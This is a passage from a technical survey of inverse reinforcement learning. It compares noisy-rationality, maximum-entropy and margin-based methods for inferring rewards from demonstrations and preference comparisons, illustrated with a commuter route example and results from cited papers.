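Choices reveal only the product βw. On the commute, weights of −1 per minute and −2 per left turn with β = 1 give the ring road a probability of 87 per cent, and so do weights of −2 and −4 with β = 0.5. Watching the driver in more places doesn't distinguish these cases if the driver is equally reliable everywhere. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that an expert who is more or less random than the learner assumes behaves exactly like an expert of the assumed reliability with a rescaled reward. A wrong β therefore doesn't affect route planning, because rescaling the reward doesn't change which route is best, but it does matter when adding two people's rewards or combining the data with a prior.

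Rescaling no longer helps if β varies from one choice to the next. Suppose the driver's reward falls by 1 for each minute and by 2 for each left turn. At a quiet junction, where β = 1, the two roads differ only by one minute, and the driver takes the quicker one 73 per cent of the time. At a busy junction, where β = 0.25, the roads differ only by one left turn, and the driver avoids the turn 62 per cent of the time. A learner that assumes a single β infers that a left turn is half as bad as an extra minute, when it is twice as bad.

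*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces the constant β with a function of the situation. This would solve the problem in the example if we knew how the driver's reliability changes between the junctions. If β can vary freely between them, any positive penalty for a minute and any positive penalty for a turn fit the two percentages. The learner would then need to see choices that trade minutes against turns at the same junction.

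### Near-duplicate paths

MaxEnt avoids label bias by counting every path as a separate alternative, but this distorts its predictions when some paths are nearly the same. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two equally good paths round an obstacle, one on the left and one on the right. Adding two near-copies of the right-hand path cuts the predicted probability of the left one from 50 to 25 per cent.

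They tested this online with 77 people, who chose a path across a small grid. Among those who saw one good path on each side, 47.5 per cent went left. Given that figure, noisy rationality predicts that 23 per cent will go left when there are three good paths on the right instead of one. Of the 37 people who saw that version, 41 per cent went left. The gap from 23 per cent was statistically significant, but with so few people the true share could be from about 25 to 57 per cent.

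The error carries over into the learned reward. If a driver goes left half the time and splits the other half evenly among the three right-hand paths, MaxEnt has to give the left path a reward log 3 (about 1.10) higher than each of the others. It therefore learns a preference for the left that the driver doesn't have.

LESS, the model that Bobu and colleagues propose, divides each path's weight by the number of similar paths, counting close ones more:

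P(z) ∝ exp(w·f(z)) / Σ s(z, z′),

where s(z, z′) is large when z and z′ have similar feature counts. It predicted that 47.5 per cent would go left in the second version, which the data did not rule out. Neither model predicted that people would favour one of the three right-hand paths over the other two.

LESS also changes how much a learner infers from each demonstration. Under noisy rationality, a path with many similar alternatives is improbable whatever the reward, so the learner infers too little from it and too much from a path with few. In simulations, each model recovered the reward better than the other when the simulated people followed that model.

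Twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a mug, and Bobu and colleagues checked how much the inferred reward changed when they sampled different sets of alternative paths. With a single demonstration and a small sample, LESS was more stable than the noisily rational model in two of the three tasks. When they pooled all twelve demonstrations, the noisily rational model was more stable. A more stable model isn't necessarily more accurate, and accuracy couldn't be checked directly because the participants' true rewards were unknown.

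### Habits

Noisy rationality treats a person's mistakes as independent of each other. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a person who has walked to work by a longer route four days running. If the reward is known, the model still predicts with high confidence that the person will take the shorter route on the fifth day.

When the reward is unknown, habit makes a learner overconfident. Suppose a commuter with c = 2, who would do best on the ring road, learned the river road years ago and never reconsidered. With the minute weight set to −1 and β to 1, one trip by the river road has a probability of 12 per cent if c = 2 and 88 per cent if c = 4, so it favours the wrong value, c = 4, by about 7.5 to 1. A learner that treats the five trips of a working week as independent favours c = 4 by about 24,000 to 1. But the driver made one decision, so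 the five trips together still favour c = 4 by only about 7.5 to 1.

Laidlaw and Dragan address this by applying the noise to whole policies instead of trips. In their model, a person chooses a policy π with probability proportional to exp(βJ(π)), where J(π) is the policy's expected total reward, and then keeps to it. Each observed action shifts the forecast towards policies that would have produced it.

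They tested the idea on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The models were given the game's objective and had to predict each player's next move. In all three kitchens tested, noisy rationality predicted no better than random guessing. The policy model did nearly as well as a model trained on a separate set of human games, although it learned about each player only from the current game, which lasted less than three minutes.

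This was a harsher test than the driving studies, where researchers fitted the reward to the trips. If drivers take a road out of habit, a fitted reward can treat that road as attractive, which improves the forecast but misstates the drivers' preferences. Laidlaw and Dragan didn't test reward learning, but they argue that a model that can't explain behaviour when the reward is known can't infer the right reward from behaviour either.

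### Risk aversion and short horizons

A learner can infer the wrong reward by misjudging how people weigh uncertain outcomes. Suppose a driver always takes a 25-minute tunnel instead of a bridge that takes 10 minutes on half of all mornings and 30 on the others. The bridge averages 20 minutes, but the driver hates slow mornings. A learner that assumes drivers care only about the average concludes that this one likes tunnels enough to accept at least five extra minutes of driving. On a new map, it would recommend a 23-minute tunnel over an open road that always takes 20, though the driver would prefer the road.

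In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated this kind of error by changing the equation that an ideal planner solves, one part at a time. Their simulated people overrated their control over chance, expected good luck, felt losses more than gains or looked only a few steps ahead. The learner had to identify the true reward from 64 candidates. When it treated these people as noisily rational, it could end up further from the truth than if it had ignored the demonstrations. In one small grid, a person who saw only four steps ahead walked to a nearby small reward without noticing a larger one further away. The learner inferred that the two rewards were about equally good.

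However, in the same simulations, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. A bias that the learner models correctly can also make behaviour more informative. In a driving simulation with four candidate rewards, a driver that planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way under all four, so the learner found out almost nothing about the reward. A driver that planned only three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake when the reward for speed was high, and its behaviour removed about half of the learner's uncertainty. The experimenters simulated all of these people because they would not have known real people's true rewards.

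### A model of error that explains everything

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a person's biases and reward can't be learned together from the same behaviour without further assumptions. They split behaviour into a reward and a planner, which is the process, biases included, that turns the reward into actions. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward.

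A commuter who takes the ring road every day may plan well and dislike travel time and left turns. The same behavior fits a commuter who enjoys both but always picks the route they would enjoy least, and one with no preferences whose planner returns the ring road whatever the reward. Watching someone in more environments reduces other kinds of reward ambiguity, but it need not reduce this one, because a planner that picks the worst option can do so in every environment.

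The usual response, preferring the simplest explanation, gives little reason to choose the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Running the program for the sensible explanation yields the behaviour, and a few more lines turn that behaviour into a planner that ignores the reward, so the empty explanation is never much longer than the sensible one. The reversed explanation adds only two minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proof, that the sensible explanation is considerably longer than the empty one, because it has to record in detail how people go wrong.

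Noisy rationality avoids the problem by fixing the planner in advance, and MMP does the same by requiring the demonstration to be nearly best. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions because they can't be derived from any amount of observation. Their theorem applies to completely unrestricted planners, so it doesn't rule out estimating the strength of a known bias.

### How far a wrong model distorts the reward

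Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors the standard models tolerate, given unlimited data. Their most encouraging result is for the action-based model behind Bayesian IRL. If the driver takes every road at each junction at least occasionally, and takes the best road most often, the learned reward gives the correct best routes on that map, however the driver's mistakes are distributed among the other roads. But if the reward must rank every policy correctly, the model tolerates only a wrong β. Maximum causal entropy also tolerates only a wrong noise level under this stricter test. A model that assumes perfect behaviour tolerates no error under either test.

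The river-road commuter fails the condition, because the habitual road is the most frequent one but not the best.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, studied how large the errors in the inferred reward can get. They used a STARC distance, which is 0 when two rewards rank all policies identically, about 0.5 when the rankings are unrelated and 1 when they are opposite. They proved that for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, an arbitrarily small change in the observed behaviour can move the inferred reward by a distance of almost 1.

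For example, in the commute, weights of −0.01 per minute and −0.02 per left turn lead MaxEnt to give every route a probability between 23 and 26 per cent. Reversing the signs, to +0.01 and +0.02, gives every route between 24 and 27 per cent, so no route's probability changes by more than four points. Requiring the reward to be large doesn't remove the problem in general, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of bonuses that cancel out.

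They found the same sensitivity to the discount rate, which is how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. Suppose a reward function gives 980 for entering a district and −1,000 for leaving it one step later. These cancel for a person who discounts by 2 per cent a step, so that person's behaviour can't reveal whether the reward function includes them. For a planner that discounts by 1 per cent, they add up to 980 − 990 = −10, which may be enough to change the route. However small the mismatch in discounting, large enough rewards and penalties will have this effect. Small mistakes about how the environment responds to actions have a similar effect.

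These are worst-case results, and one bad pair of rewards is enough to prove them. A weighted sum of minutes and left turns can't include huge cancelling bonuses, so it avoids the discounting example. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the rewards may help, but warn that the true reward must then be among those allowed. A designer could easily leave out something the driver cares about, such as passing a bakery they like.

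*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a milder conclusion from a stronger assumption, which is that a slightly mistaken expert behaves in every environment as a noisily rational expert with a nearby reward would. Under this assumption, the learned reward transfers about as well as the expert performs, apart from the usual error from limited data. An expert with a slightly wrong idea of the task may fit the assumption, but an expert with a habit tied to one road doesn't, because the habit won't appear in environments without that road.

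### Do margin methods assume less?

MMP has no β and no formula for mistakes, which should help when the formula is wrong. It does help with near-duplicate paths, because the hinge loss depends only on the strongest rival and so doesn't change when copies of a path are added. For the driver who goes left half the time, MMP gives left and right the same reward however many versions of the right-hand path the map contains, provided that the task loss treats those versions as one route.

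The hinge loss does not solve the problem of the two junctions. With a small penalty on the weights, it gives every majority the same reward gap, whatever the majority's size, so it treats a left turn as being as bad as one extra minute. MaxEnt estimated half a minute, and the true value is two minutes, so both methods are wrong.

MMP has no advantage on habits. For the river-road commuter, it finds weights with c above 3, under which the habitual route beats every other route by its margin and the slack is zero. It would return the same weights after one trip or a hundred, with no estimate of confidence in either case. Rawat and Rust repeat a criticism from 2010 that margin methods assume a single reward under which the demonstration is clearly best. That assumption is wrong when the demonstrator is acting from habit.

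Skalse and Abate did not analyse margin methods. Slack lets MMP tolerate more imperfection than the perfect-behaviour model in their theorems, but less than the action-based model. The action-based model only requires the best road to be the driver's most common choice, whereas the hinge loss, with equal task losses, can fail to identify that road unless the driver takes it more than half the time.

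A method that assumes less about mistakes can rule out fewer rewards. The driver who takes the river road out of habit loses the equivalent of two minutes a day. With that loss as its bound, the method of Kim and colleagues would keep every value of c from 2 upwards, including the true one.

### Better models of the demonstrator

The simplest fix for probabilistic methods is to fit a separate β for each demonstrator. Suppose one driver's fitted weights are −1 and −2 and another's are −0.25 and −0.5. If we assume that both have the same reward, the second driver is a quarter as reliable, and a learner can give that driver's trips less influence. But the data fit equally well if the second driver is just as reliable and cares a quarter as much about everything, so the separate β values depend on assuming a shared reward.

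A heavier-tailed likelihood can account for slips, rare mistakes so bad that noisy rationality makes them very unlikely. For example, the commuter misses the exit one day in ten. Fitting plain MaxEnt to these trips gives the city centre and the river road a probability of 19 per cent each, although the driver never uses them, and gives the missed exit only 0.5 per cent. If we instead assume that the driver follows MaxEnt on most days but picks a route completely at random on a fraction ε of them, the best fit has ε at about 13 per cent and gives the ring road 90 per cent and the missed exit about 3 per cent. The average log loss falls from 0.96 to 0.44.

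But the improved model no longer determines c. Once it attributes the mistakes to random days, the fit keeps improving as the weights grow, and the loss approaches the same value for any c between 1 and 3. Plain MaxEnt's estimate of 5/3 came from treating the missed exits as informative. The heavier tail also doesn't help with habits, because a habitual route is the one usually taken.

Other researchers build specific biases into the model. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review versions for people who are sensitive to risk and for people who discount hyperbolically, meaning steeply over the near future and more gently later. They also describe an attempt to learn the planner from data in a separate step, which ran into significant practical difficulties. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight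 for Human Decision-Making* (2026) is a recent attempt to model people who look further ahead in some situations than in others.

Most of these models still assume that the person's way of choosing stays fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops that assumption and studies a demonstrator who is still learning what works. A new commuter may try the city centre in the first week and the river road in the second before settling on the ring road. A model with a fixed policy averages the three and makes the driver look erratic, but the order of the trips shows that the driver has learned to prefer the ring road.

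## Why did probabilistic models displace margin methods, and how completely?

Osa and colleagues wrote in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) that early work on IRL favoured maximising a margin and that maximum entropy had since become dominant. Their table of methods lists seven margin papers, dated 2000 to 2011, and nine maximum entropy papers, dated 2007 to 2016. They count two Bayesian IRL papers as maximum entropy, which stretches the label, but moving them would not change the pattern. They attribute the principle's appeal to its sound basis in information theory. Theoretical elegance explains the shift less well than what researchers could build once they had a distribution over paths.

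### Guessing what the record leaves out

A distribution over paths assigns a probability to any piece of a path, so it still works when part of the trip is missing or has not happened yet. Take a driver who has set off but not arrived. For a possible destination G, MaxEnt gives the stretch driven so far the probability

P(stretch | G) = exp(reward of the stretch) × Z(here to G) / Z(home to G),

where Z(here to G) adds up exp(reward) over all the ways of finishing the trip from the driver's present position. MaxEnt's backward pass from G already computes Z at every junction, so one pass per destination supplies both totals.

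Bayes' theorem turns these probabilities into a forecast of the destination, such as whether the car on the bridge is bound for the office or the airport. The weights come from earlier trips to any destination, so the forecast can include places the driver has never been.

The same sum handles gaps in the training data. If a tracker loses its signal for part of a trip, the likelihood of the incomplete record is the total probability of all the paths consistent with it. The gradient becomes the model's average feature counts over those paths minus its average over all paths. With incomplete records, the objective may have several peaks.

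Margin methods can also handle gaps in a demonstration by filling them with the single best path that agrees with the record, much as the corridor version of maximum margin planning (MMP) replaces the demonstration with the best path nearby. But this commits the learner to one completion.

Maximum entropy also makes it easy to add new requirements. Osa and colleagues describe a 2016 method by Shiarlis and colleagues that learns from both failed and successful demonstrations. The learner must still match the feature counts of the successes, and an extra term favours policies whose counts differ from those of the failures. A commuter could mark the missed-exit trips as failures, and the learner would learn from them what to avoid.

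### Estimating the sum over paths

The two-pass calculation of Z needs a finite map and known outcomes for every action. A robot arm has neither. It moves through a continuous range of positions, and nobody can write down exactly what will happen when it pushes an unfamiliar object. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, therefore estimated Z from samples. Draw M paths from some distribution q, and then

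Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(R(z)) / q(z),

where R(z) is the reward of path z, which may now come from a neural network instead of a weighted sum. Dividing by q(z) corrects for the fact that q draws some paths more often than others.

The accuracy of the estimate depends heavily on q. On the commute, with weights of −1 per minute and −2 per left turn, the ring road accounts for 87 per cent of Z. If q draws the four routes with equal probability, ten draws miss the ring road about 6 per cent of the time, and the estimate is then less than half the true value. With millions of possible paths, nearly every such draw would be useless. The best q is the MaxEnt distribution itself, for which every draw gives exactly Z, because exp(R(z)) divided by exp(R(z))/Z is Z. But sampling from it requires a policy that already behaves well under the current reward.

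Finn and colleagues solve both problems together:

1. Run the current policy on the robot and add the resulting paths to a pool.
2. Estimate Z from the pool, and adjust the reward network to make the demonstrations more likely.
3. Improve the policy a little for the new reward, with a bonus for randomness, and return to step 1.

The bonus for randomness moves the policy towards the MaxEnt distribution, so its paths become steadily better samples for estimating Z. Earlier sampling methods kept q fixed, either uniform or close to the demonstrations. Step 3 uses a reinforcement learning method that fits simple local models of the robot's motion to the sampled paths, so the dynamics don't need to be known in advance. Older IRL algorithms solved the whole planning problem again after each change to the reward, whereas this loop only updates the policy slightly.

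As usual, each gradient step on the network raises the reward of the demonstrated paths and lowers that of the sampled paths, in proportion to exp(R(z))/q(z). Finn and colleagues show that leaving out the division by q, as some earlier work had proposed, gives an inconsistent estimate and fails to recover good rewards. They also had to add the demonstrations to small batches of samples. In the commute example, if a batch contains no ring-road trip, the learner can raise the ring road's reward without limit, because the estimate of Z does not rise with it.

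In one test, a robot learned from human demonstrations to place a dish gently in a plate rack, without any hand-designed features. But a neural network can represent far more rewards than a weighted sum of a few features, which makes reward ambiguity worse, so Finn and colleagues added two new penalties to limit it. They also suggest keeping the trained policy when there are too few demonstrations to learn a reward that works everywhere.

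This recipe did not need a probabilistic model. Reinforcement learning could equally well use samples from the robot to search for the strongest rival path that MMP needs. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) describes an earlier algorithm by Ho and others that did something close to this for Abbeel and Ng's feature matching, training large neural network policies without a model of the dynamics. Unknown dynamics therefore did not rule out margin methods, but MaxEnt was a more convenient fit because the random policy it requires also explores and supplies good samples.

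### Training against a classifier

In 2016 two papers connected IRL to generative adversarial networks (GANs), then a new and popular way to generate images. In a GAN, a generator produces samples and a discriminator estimates the probability that a given sample is real. The two train against each other until the generator's samples look real.

Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, showed that guided cost learning is a GAN with a particular discriminator. Real samples are demonstrations, and the generator is the policy, which produces path z with a known probability q(z). The best possible discriminator gives the answer p(z)/(p(z) + q(z)), where p is the demonstrator's distribution. If we put the MaxEnt formula in place of the unknown p, the discriminator becomes

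D(z) = [exp(R(z))/Z] / [exp(R(z))/Z + q(z)].

Suppose the reward model gives the ring road a probability of 87 per cent and the policy takes it 60 per cent of the time. Then D is about 0.59, so a ring-road trip is slightly more likely to have come from the driver than from the policy. If the model gives the river road a probability of 12 per cent and the policy takes it 30 per cent of the time, D is about 0.28. The policy can fool the discriminator better by shifting trips from the river road to the ring road.

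Three facts complete the equivalence. The value of Z that minimises the discriminator's loss is the importance-sampling estimate. With that value, the gradient of the loss with respect to the reward's parameters is the MaxEnt gradient. And the generator's loss is the average of log((1 − D)/D), which works out as

average of log q(z) − R(z) + log Z.

The generator cannot affect log Z, so minimising this loss means maximising reward plus entropy, just as in step 3 of the loop above.

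Ho and Ermon reached a similar conclusion in a different way. They showed that when a policy is trained on a reward learned by maximum causal entropy, its behavior depends on the penalty placed on rewards. With no penalty, the policy visits every state and takes every action exactly as often as the expert. This is useless when there are few demonstrations, because the policy would have to avoid everything the expert did not happen to do. With a penalty, the policy matches the expert's frequencies as closely as it can, and the penalty determines how distance from them is measured.

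Abbeel and Ng's method is one case of this result. If the reward must be a weighted sum of features with a weight vector of length at most one, the distance is the Euclidean distance between feature counts. For a learner that always drives through the city centre and a commuter who averages 25 minutes and 3 left turns, that distance is √34, or about 5.8, which is also the largest margin by which the commuter can outscore the learner under any such reward. The early margin methods were therefore already games between a learner and a reward, and adversarial training descends from them as much as from MaxEnt.

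Ho and Ermon's own penalty produces generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which a neural network classifies single state–action pairs as the expert's or the learner's. Unlike the discriminator above, this classifier does not include q. Once the learner matches the expert, the best classifier outputs one half everywhere, so it provides no reward to reuse. Ho and Ermon accepted this because they doubted that a reward was needed when the aim is to act like the expert.

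Ho and Ermon tested GAIL, the best-known descendant of maximum causal entropy IRL, on nine simulated control tasks. On a humanoid, it matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while copying actions directly never got past 60 per cent of the expert's performance. Two feature-matching methods did worse on a four-legged robot than choosing actions at random. But those methods could use only weighted sums of fixed features, so the result mostly shows the value of a flexible reward. The entropy term mattered little, since Ho and Ermon switched it off in eight of the nine tasks.

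### Accuracy, convenience and fashion

Better accuracy was only a limited reason for researchers to switch to probabilistic models. MaxEnt had beaten MMP on Pittsburgh taxi trips in 2008 and in simulations in 2011, but probabilistic and margin methods had tied on parsing. The large comparison on Google Maps trips came in 2023, long after the field had switched.

Neural networks don't explain the shift either. According to Osa and colleagues, the first deep networks for IRL, in 2010, used the margin objective, and the same networks would have worked with MaxEnt. A smooth likelihood is easier to work with than the hinge loss, which has kinks, but the kinks aren't a great obstacle, since MMP can be trained despite them.

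Mathematics shared with other fields probably mattered more. The log-sum recursion of maximum causal entropy also underlies a popular family of reinforcement learning algorithms, so researchers who learn rewards can reuse their code. Economists had separately derived the same choice probabilities. Osa and colleagues credit John Rust's 1994 work, which treats people as making the best choice subject to random influences that the economist cannot see. A method connected to control, economics and image generation attracts more users, whatever its accuracy. The timing of the GAN papers suggests that fashion explains some of the shift, though how much is impossible to measure.

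### Where margin losses stayed

Margin methods keep a clear technical advantage wherever finding the best option is much easier than summing over all of them. If a firm assigns 30 parcels to 30 drivers and each pairing has its own reward, there are about 2.7 × 10^32 possible assignments. A standard algorithm finds the best one almost instantly, and it can include the task loss because that loss is a sum over pairings. Computing Z exactly, however, means computing a matrix permanent, for which nobody knows a fast exact method. Delivery rounds are difficult for a similar reason. The backward pass would have to track which stops the van has already visited, and 100 stops give more than 10^30 possible sets of visited stops.

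Inverse optimisation often deals with problems like these, which helps explain why Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues chose a margin-type loss for learning from delivery drivers. That loss requires only a solver for the best route, just as MMP requires only one planner call per demonstration. Approximate sampling could make MaxEnt usable here, but the quality of the answer would then depend on the samples.

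Planners for self-driving cars also use margins. *End-to-End Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2019) trains a network to score positions around the car over the next few seconds, using laser scans and a map. The planner samples physically feasible trajectories and picks the one with the best total score. Training pushes the human driver's trajectory to score better than each sampled one by a margin that grows with the distance between the two and with any traffic violations in the sampled one. The hinge loss is enough because the car needs only one trajectory, and the margin gives engineers a direct way to make dangerous alternatives score badly. Computation can't explain the choice, because a softmax over a fixed list of candidates takes hardly more computation than a maximum.

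A third use is in deep Q-learning from demonstrations (DQfD), which Hester and colleagues introduced in 2017. Here the learner does receive rewards, and demonstrations give it a head start. Q-learning estimates the action values Q(s, a) from those rewards. If it trains only on good demonstrations, nothing tells it that the actions nobody tried are worse. DQfD therefore adds a hinge loss on the demonstrated action d,

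max over a of [Q(s, a) + margin(a)] − Q(s, d),

where the margin is zero for d itself. If the demonstrated action has a value of 10, an untried one a value of 12 and the margin is 1, the loss is 3, and training pushes the untried action down. With a handful of actions, the maximum takes no planner at all.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations*, object that this loss makes the learner copy the demonstrator's mistakes. In a small grid world with two paths to the goal, they demonstrated only the longer one, and both DQfD and their own method learned it. After further practice in the grid world, their method found the shorter path, but DQfD stayed on the longer one because the hinge loss kept penalising any departure from it.

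Normalized actor-critic replaces the hinge loss with MaxEnt's normaliser. It subtracts the log-sum-exp of all the action values from the value of the chosen action, so raising the demonstrated action's value holds the others down. If the recorded reward is bad, the update reverses and discourages the demonstrated action. In a racing game with demonstrations from three non-experts, DQfD started out ahead, but normalized actor-critic soon overtook it.

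Gao and colleagues also corrupted demonstrations from a trained agent by replacing 30, 50 or 80 per cent of its actions with the worst available ones. DQfD did badly on these, but simply copying the demonstrations with a cross-entropy loss, the probabilistic counterpart of the hinge, did worse. The objection therefore applies to any loss that rewards imitation whether or not the demonstrated actions are good. Their method avoids this problem by using the recorded rewards to tell good actions from bad, which IRL cannot do because, by definition, it has no recorded rewards.

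### What researchers use now

Within IRL, probabilistic models have displaced margin methods almost completely. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou et al., 2025) describes adversarial methods such as GAIL as predominant. It also mentions an argument that classic methods, including Abbeel and Ng's, belong to the same family because they implicitly solve the same game. In that broad sense, the margin idea of finding the reward that best separates expert from learner is still widespread, though MMP's task loss has disappeared.

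Adversarial training is often unstable because the reward and the policy keep changing in response to each other. Several newer methods avoid it, and Chen, Zou and colleagues show that the main ones maximise the likelihood of the expert's actions, explicitly or implicitly. With plenty of data, this amounts to minimising the soft-value loss from *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and the gradient is the MaxEnt update with a neural network in place of the weighted sum.

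PIRO penalises large changes to the reward between rounds. In theory, this guarantees that the likelihood never falls, provided each policy is exactly optimal for its reward. The working version relaxes this because the guaranteed steps are too small to be useful. On a simulated four-legged robot with a single demonstration, PIRO's average score was 5,967, against 5,926 for the expert, 5,383 for the best rival and 997 for GAIL. On a one-legged hopper, GAIL scored 3,536 and PIRO 3,362. PIRO's developers ran all the baselines themselves with standardised batch sizes and training steps, which may have suited some methods less than others. They compared PIRO with twelve methods, but not with MMP.

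Textbooks have been slower to drop margin methods. The October 2026 version of *Principles of Robot Autonomy* teaches Abbeel and Ng's method, MMP and MaxEnt side by side. It says MMP's slack variables yield an informative reward even from imperfect demonstrations. That is true for the commuter who misses the exit one day in ten, but MMP returns a reward of zero for the one who misses it one day in four. The book also describes MaxEnt as seeking a "distribution over reward functions", although its formulas define a distribution over paths. That description would fit Bayesian IRL, which the chapter does not cover.

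## Why do hinge losses survive in ranking and preference learning?

Margin losses have nearly disappeared from IRL, but researchers still use them when people compare behaviours instead of demonstrating them. For example, a rater reads two summaries of the same article, or watches two clips of a simulated robot, and picks the better one. Almost anyone can say which of two attempts looks more like a backflip, even though few people could steer a robot through one.

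Pairwise comparisons remove two problems that distinguished maximum-margin from probabilistic methods on road networks. MaxEnt's sum over paths shrinks to two terms. One option also has a majority unless the vote is tied, so the hinge loss can find the better one.

### Three losses for one vote

Let m be the reward of the answer the rater preferred minus the reward of the other answer. With two options, noisy rationality becomes the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives the rater's choice the probability

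1 / (1 + exp(−m)).

Three losses are common for fitting the rewards:

- the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−m)), which is minus the log of the Bradley–Terry probability
- the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m)
- the squared loss, (m − 1)²

Suppose many raters compare the same two answers, and a share p of them prefer answer A. Each loss then has its own best reward gap between A and the other answer:

| Share preferring A | Logistic gap | Hinge gap | Squared gap |
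| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | anything from −1 to 1 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 100% | no finite value | anything from 1 up | 1 |

The logistic gap is the log of the odds, which *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves for preferences in general. The hinge gap does not depend on the size of the majority, as it did not with two routes. For the squared loss, the average over raters is p(m − 1)² + (1 − p)(m + 1)², where m is now A's lead, and this is smallest at m = 2p − 1. The squared gap therefore reveals the size of the majority, but it can never exceed 1.

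If raters click the wrong button for one label in ten, a true 90 per cent majority looks like 82 per cent. The logistic gap falls from 2.20 to 1.52 and the squared gap from 0.8 to 0.64, while the hinge gap stays at 1. Random errors change the hinge gap for this pair only if they overturn the majority.

This stability is useful only if nobody needs the size of the gap. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train language models on comparisons, the learned reward feeds a second stage. That stage raises the model's expected reward, minus a penalty of τ times the KL divergence from a reference model. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, write out the best policy for this objective, which gives each answer y a probability proportional to

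π_ref(y) × exp(reward(y)/τ),

where π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability for y. Suppose the reference model finds two answers equally likely and τ = 1. With logistic rewards, the trained model gives the better answer 70 per cent when 70 per cent of raters preferred it, and 90 per cent when 90 per cent did. With hinge rewards it gives 73 per cent in both cases, and with squared rewards 60 and 69 per cent. A system that only picks the highest-scoring of several answers would behave the same under all three.

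Even a reward learned with a logistic loss is meaningful only as a difference between answers, because adding the same number to every answer's reward leaves every Bradley–Terry probability unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on new pairs, its calibration and the behaviour it produces, and warns against reading its raw score as an absolute utility.

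### When several answers share scores

The guarantee that the hinge loss follows the majority assumes that every pair can have its own gap. A reward model gives each answer one score, so the gaps are linked: A's lead over C must equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. Suppose raters compare three answers equally often, with these results:

| Pair | Share preferring the first | Logistic gap | Hinge gap | Squared gap |
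| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 60% | 0.41 | 1 | 0.2 |
| B and C | 55% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.1 |
| A and C | 65% | 0.61 | 1 | 0.3 |

The hinge loss ties B with C, although raters preferred B. Giving both A and B a lead of 1 over the next answer would put A ahead of C by 2, and the extra loss on raters who preferred C to A would outweigh the gain. The hinge loss therefore limits A's lead over C to 1 and gives all of it to the pair with the larger majority, A over B. When raters prefer the first answer 70 per cent of the time in all three pairs, the hinge gaps are 1, 1 and 2, which gives the right order. Shared scores therefore hurt the hinge loss mainly when votes are close.

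Shared scores can also prevent the Bradley–Terry model from fitting the votes. If 70 per cent of raters prefer A to B and 70 per cent prefer B to C, the model requires about 84 per cent to prefer A to C. If the true figure is 70 per cent, the best fit predicts 64, 64 and 76 per cent for the three pairs. Wills and colleagues call the size of this mismatch the triangle-curl, and show that a larger network can't remove it, because no set of scores fits the votes. The preferences in this example still have a consistent order, but if raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no scores can rank all three pairs correctly. This limitation comes from using scores, so it affects all three losses.

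### From search results to robots

The hinge loss entered preference learning through web search, where only the order of the results matters. *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (Joachims, 2002) trains a search engine on the links that people click. A click doesn't measure a page's absolute relevance, because people rarely look far down the list. If someone clicks the first, third and seventh links, they probably saw the second and passed over it, so the third is probably more relevant than the second. By the same reasoning, the seventh is probably more relevant than the second, fourth, fifth and sixth.

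Joachims scored each page by a weighted sum of features, such as how many words it shares with the query. Finding the weights that put the most pairs in the right order is NP-hard in general. The ranking support vector machine instead solves the maximum margin planning problem with a single rival for each demonstration and a task loss of 1, so the preferred page in each pair should score at least 1 higher than the other. In a test on a search engine that combined results from several others, the method adapted the ranking to a particular group of users and outperformed Google after a couple of hundred training examples.

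Robotics researchers used the same optimisation to learn rewards. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) worked on swarms of robots, where an expert can recognise good behaviour but can't demonstrate it or write down a reward for the individual robot. In their earlier method, a robot demonstrates a policy, the expert says whether it beats the best one so far, and a ranking support vector machine learns weights from the answers. The robot then looks for a better policy and demonstrates again.

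Akrour and colleagues found that the single maximum-margin solution gives zero weight to any situation that no earlier demonstration reached, so the reward never encourages the robot to explore. Unseen mud got a reward of zero for the same reason. APRIL instead considers all the weight vectors that agree with the expert's answers, and picks the next demonstration based on how much the expert's answer is likely to help. On two small simulated problems, it learned a competent policy from about two dozen rankings.

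In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues followed Akrour and colleagues' basic approach but used neural networks and the Bradley–Terry model. Contractors compared one- to two-second clips from Atari games and simulated robots. The system learned from comparisons covering less than 1 per cent of the agent's experience. Christiano and colleagues likened the reward to a chess player's Elo rating, where the difference between two ratings predicts who will win.

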